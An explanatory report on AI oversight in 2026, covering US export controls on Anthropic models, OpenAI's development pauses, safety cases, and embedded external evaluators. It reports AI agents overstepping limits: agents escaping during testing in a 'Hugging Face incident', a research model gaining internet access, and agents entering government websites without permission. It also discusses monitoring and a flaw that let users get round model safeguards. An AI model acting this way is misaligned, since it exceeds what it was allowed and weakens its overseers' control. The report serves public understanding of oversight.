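The US federal government gave up most of its leverage over AI developers in 2025, but in June 2026 it applied export controls to an AI model, a much harsher measure than any it had given up. Two months earlier, Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to selected partners. Officials had not yet applied export controls to any AI model, so no such order forced the company to be careful, although it may have hoped to avoid one.

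### The government blocks two models

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its newest models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and says it was taken through a letter to one company. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but that the company understood officials had learned of a way to get around the models' safeguards.

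Officials soon let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted partners, and on 30 June they withdrew the controls on both models, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards by then. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW, and OpenAI negotiated with officials before releasing it widely. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved that release.

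Unlike the publishers of the public scorecards, officials could take a product off the market overnight. But they had no benchmark to apply, because they and the companies had not agreed how serious a flaw in a model's safeguards had to be to warrant concern. One source told Axios that such a standard might have made the export controls unnecessary (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*). The reporting duty that President Trump had scrapped covered this kind of flaw.

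The block led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards within three weeks. It also gave safety staff at every developer a new argument for fixing flaws, since an unfixed one might lose the company all its customers for a product. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on television that a company really wants to be confident in its safety claims. But when conditions are this vague, a company may learn to keep officials happy instead of meeting any particular standard. The administration was still working on a voluntary framework, due on 1 August.

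### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's framework still contained its rule for halting development at the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its upcoming Astra model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it disclosed a broader two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

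OpenAI attributed the new safeguards to the evidence about Astra and to July's Hugging Face incident, but its representatives disagreed somewhat about which mattered more. The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. At a briefing the same day, Mia Glaese said that everything OpenAI was doing was meant to prevent a repeat of the incident, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. The dates suggest that both accounts are partly right. OpenAI stopped some research immediately after the incident but imposed extra restrictions on Astra only when it reached its finding under the framework.

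The Astra restrictions are therefore good evidence that a promise to pause can survive a period of weak pressure and still affect what a company does. OpenAI reported that they delayed its research, and it estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Anthropic did not pause, and argued that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was thus willing to pause alone, at least briefly, but that doesn't refute Anthropic's argument for dropping its own promise, because Anthropic feared a pause that might last years.

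Law may have helped, since California's SB 53 and the EU's rules were both enforceable by August, but OpenAI mentioned neither in its two announcements. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily told the Trump administration about the delay. What happened to Anthropic in June gave OpenAI an obvious reason to do so. California's investigation of the Hugging Face incident began only in September, so it cannot explain the August decisions.

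OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August without needing any outsider's agreement. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said its safeguards were good enough for release. The framework lets OpenAI decide for itself when the danger is under control, even though the company wanted to sell the model. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, and California's law would not stop it from weakening the halting rule.

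### The second pause and a delayed release

OpenAI paused work again after a research model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarises the company's later account. Based on that account, the incident most likely triggered the pause, but OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny at the time. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, connects the pause with the company's disclosure that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission.

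On 28 September OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This is the year's clearest case of safety staff apparently getting their way over an important product, something the Superalignment team had failed to do over computing power in 2024. But executives had their own reasons to look careful that week, because company leaders were due at the White House the next day and Altman was about to address OpenAI's annual conference for software developers.

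### Safety cases and staged reviews

Unlike a temporary pause, a permanent procedure can affect every later model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI.

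By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required each model to pass a safety review before moving from research to everyday use by staff, and another before public release. These reviews address a weakness in the power to stop releases, which was of little use when the Hugging Face agents escaped during testing.

OpenAI says the new requirements slow its releases. This suggests that they affect practice, but the delays also give managers a reason to loosen them later. Its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, so neither body necessarily examines every case. The committee would probably be the main obstacle if managers tried to abandon the reviews, because OpenAI's agreement with California preserves the committee's authority over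 safety and no outsider has a comparable veto.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers had let outsiders examine their internal work well before the pressure returned. In October 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and it reviewed another in March 2026. METR also had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This practice grew while federal pressure was weak, so the later pressure could have extended it but did not start it.

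After the summer's incidents, evaluators pressed for much more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It calls for evaluators to work inside companies with employee-level access. Amodei had already proposed something similar for Anthropic in a September essay. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Altman responded to Anthropic on 12 September by promising the same for OpenAI.

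The federal government then asked for less than the companies' leaders had offered. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both the accord and the company's own stronger pledge. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its assessors, but thezvi notes that it did not mention Altman's pledge. So rivalry seems to have produced the more ambitious promise, but OpenAI measured itself against the accord, which was easier to meet.

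On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessors. It encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer privileges. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, still needs the company's permission to publish.

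OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements, and thezvi quotes terms from all four.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication | Company's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | No approval needed | Can remove narrow categories, such as customer data; METR can publicly dispute a removal |
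| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and records | Two reports | Can request removal of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected alignment tests | One report, covering released models only | Approves Transluce's staff, decides requests for more access and can request removals |
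| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from one large training run | Findings after OpenAI removes confidential information | Agrees the scope and access; METR sets its priorities within them |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models during training | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Agrees the scope and access |

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. An OpenAI researcher who thinks her colleagues skipped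 a test could therefore tell Apollo only with the company's knowledge, whereas a researcher at Anthropic could mention it to METR in ordinary conversation.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Its terms have already improved in one respect. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, could publish only a broad summary of their July and August tests of OpenAI's monitoring, and could not say what OpenAI had removed. Apollo and Transluce can now explain publicly how such limits affected their conclusions.

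Time also limits what evaluators can find. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the researchers acknowledged the problem themselves. The new pilots last much longer, but thezvi points out that none of them is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They may detect a deceptive model but miss a neglected rule. METR's remit at Anthropic includes the company's safety practices, so it has a better chance of finding decoupling there.

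Transluce's agreement could strengthen insiders because OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access directly to the committee. This gives the committee information that does not come through the managers it oversees. The nuclear industry's private reports to chief executives worked in a similar way, although utilities also had insurers and a regulator to fear.

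OpenAI can end its arrangements by letting them expire. It and Transluce plan a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but those examiners have a legal right to be there, while METR has only the company's agreement. If METR lost access, it could announce that publicly, and any journalist could understand it. This makes the arrangement somewhat harder to abandon quietly than a technical threshold in a long policy, but no outsider can force either company to continue.

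### Staff under pressure

The new arrangements depend on employees being willing to talk to outsiders, and OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers in a dispute over such communication. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on confidential information and were not fired for raising safety concerns, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. Outsiders cannot judge the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared. Either way, the dismissals may make other staff more guarded with evaluators.

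David Robinson, who had helped draft OpenAI's framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned and published his criticism on 3 October. He wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's article came out within days of the company doing both, so he evidently did not think the pauses had fixed the underlying problem.

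On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

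The Axios report shows that the worry had spread beyond a few people who had resigned, but two dozen sources are too few to show how many employees share it. It also leaves unclear how much influence the worried employees had. Employees who could persuade their company internally would have less reason to speak anonymously to a reporter, and some said they feared executives would put profit first. But both companies had recently slowed something down, and the publicity gave the employees possible allies in Congress. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear from them directly.

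Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model could be a sign of staff influence, since it came amid these discussions. The company said the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Nobody has published an account of who argued for the delay.

### Proposals for a common limit

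On 1 December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards that would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crossed each agreed threshold. OpenAI said it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Common rules would remove much of that disadvantage.

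OpenAI's proposal came hours after Amodei presented ideas for legislation on the pace of AI development. OpenAI did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would have. It suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, conceded that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare. Outsiders also cannot check the figures OpenAI published, because they come from its internal code. Unless someone else takes the measurements, each company would report how close it was to the limit, much as chemical companies once graded themselves under Responsible Care.
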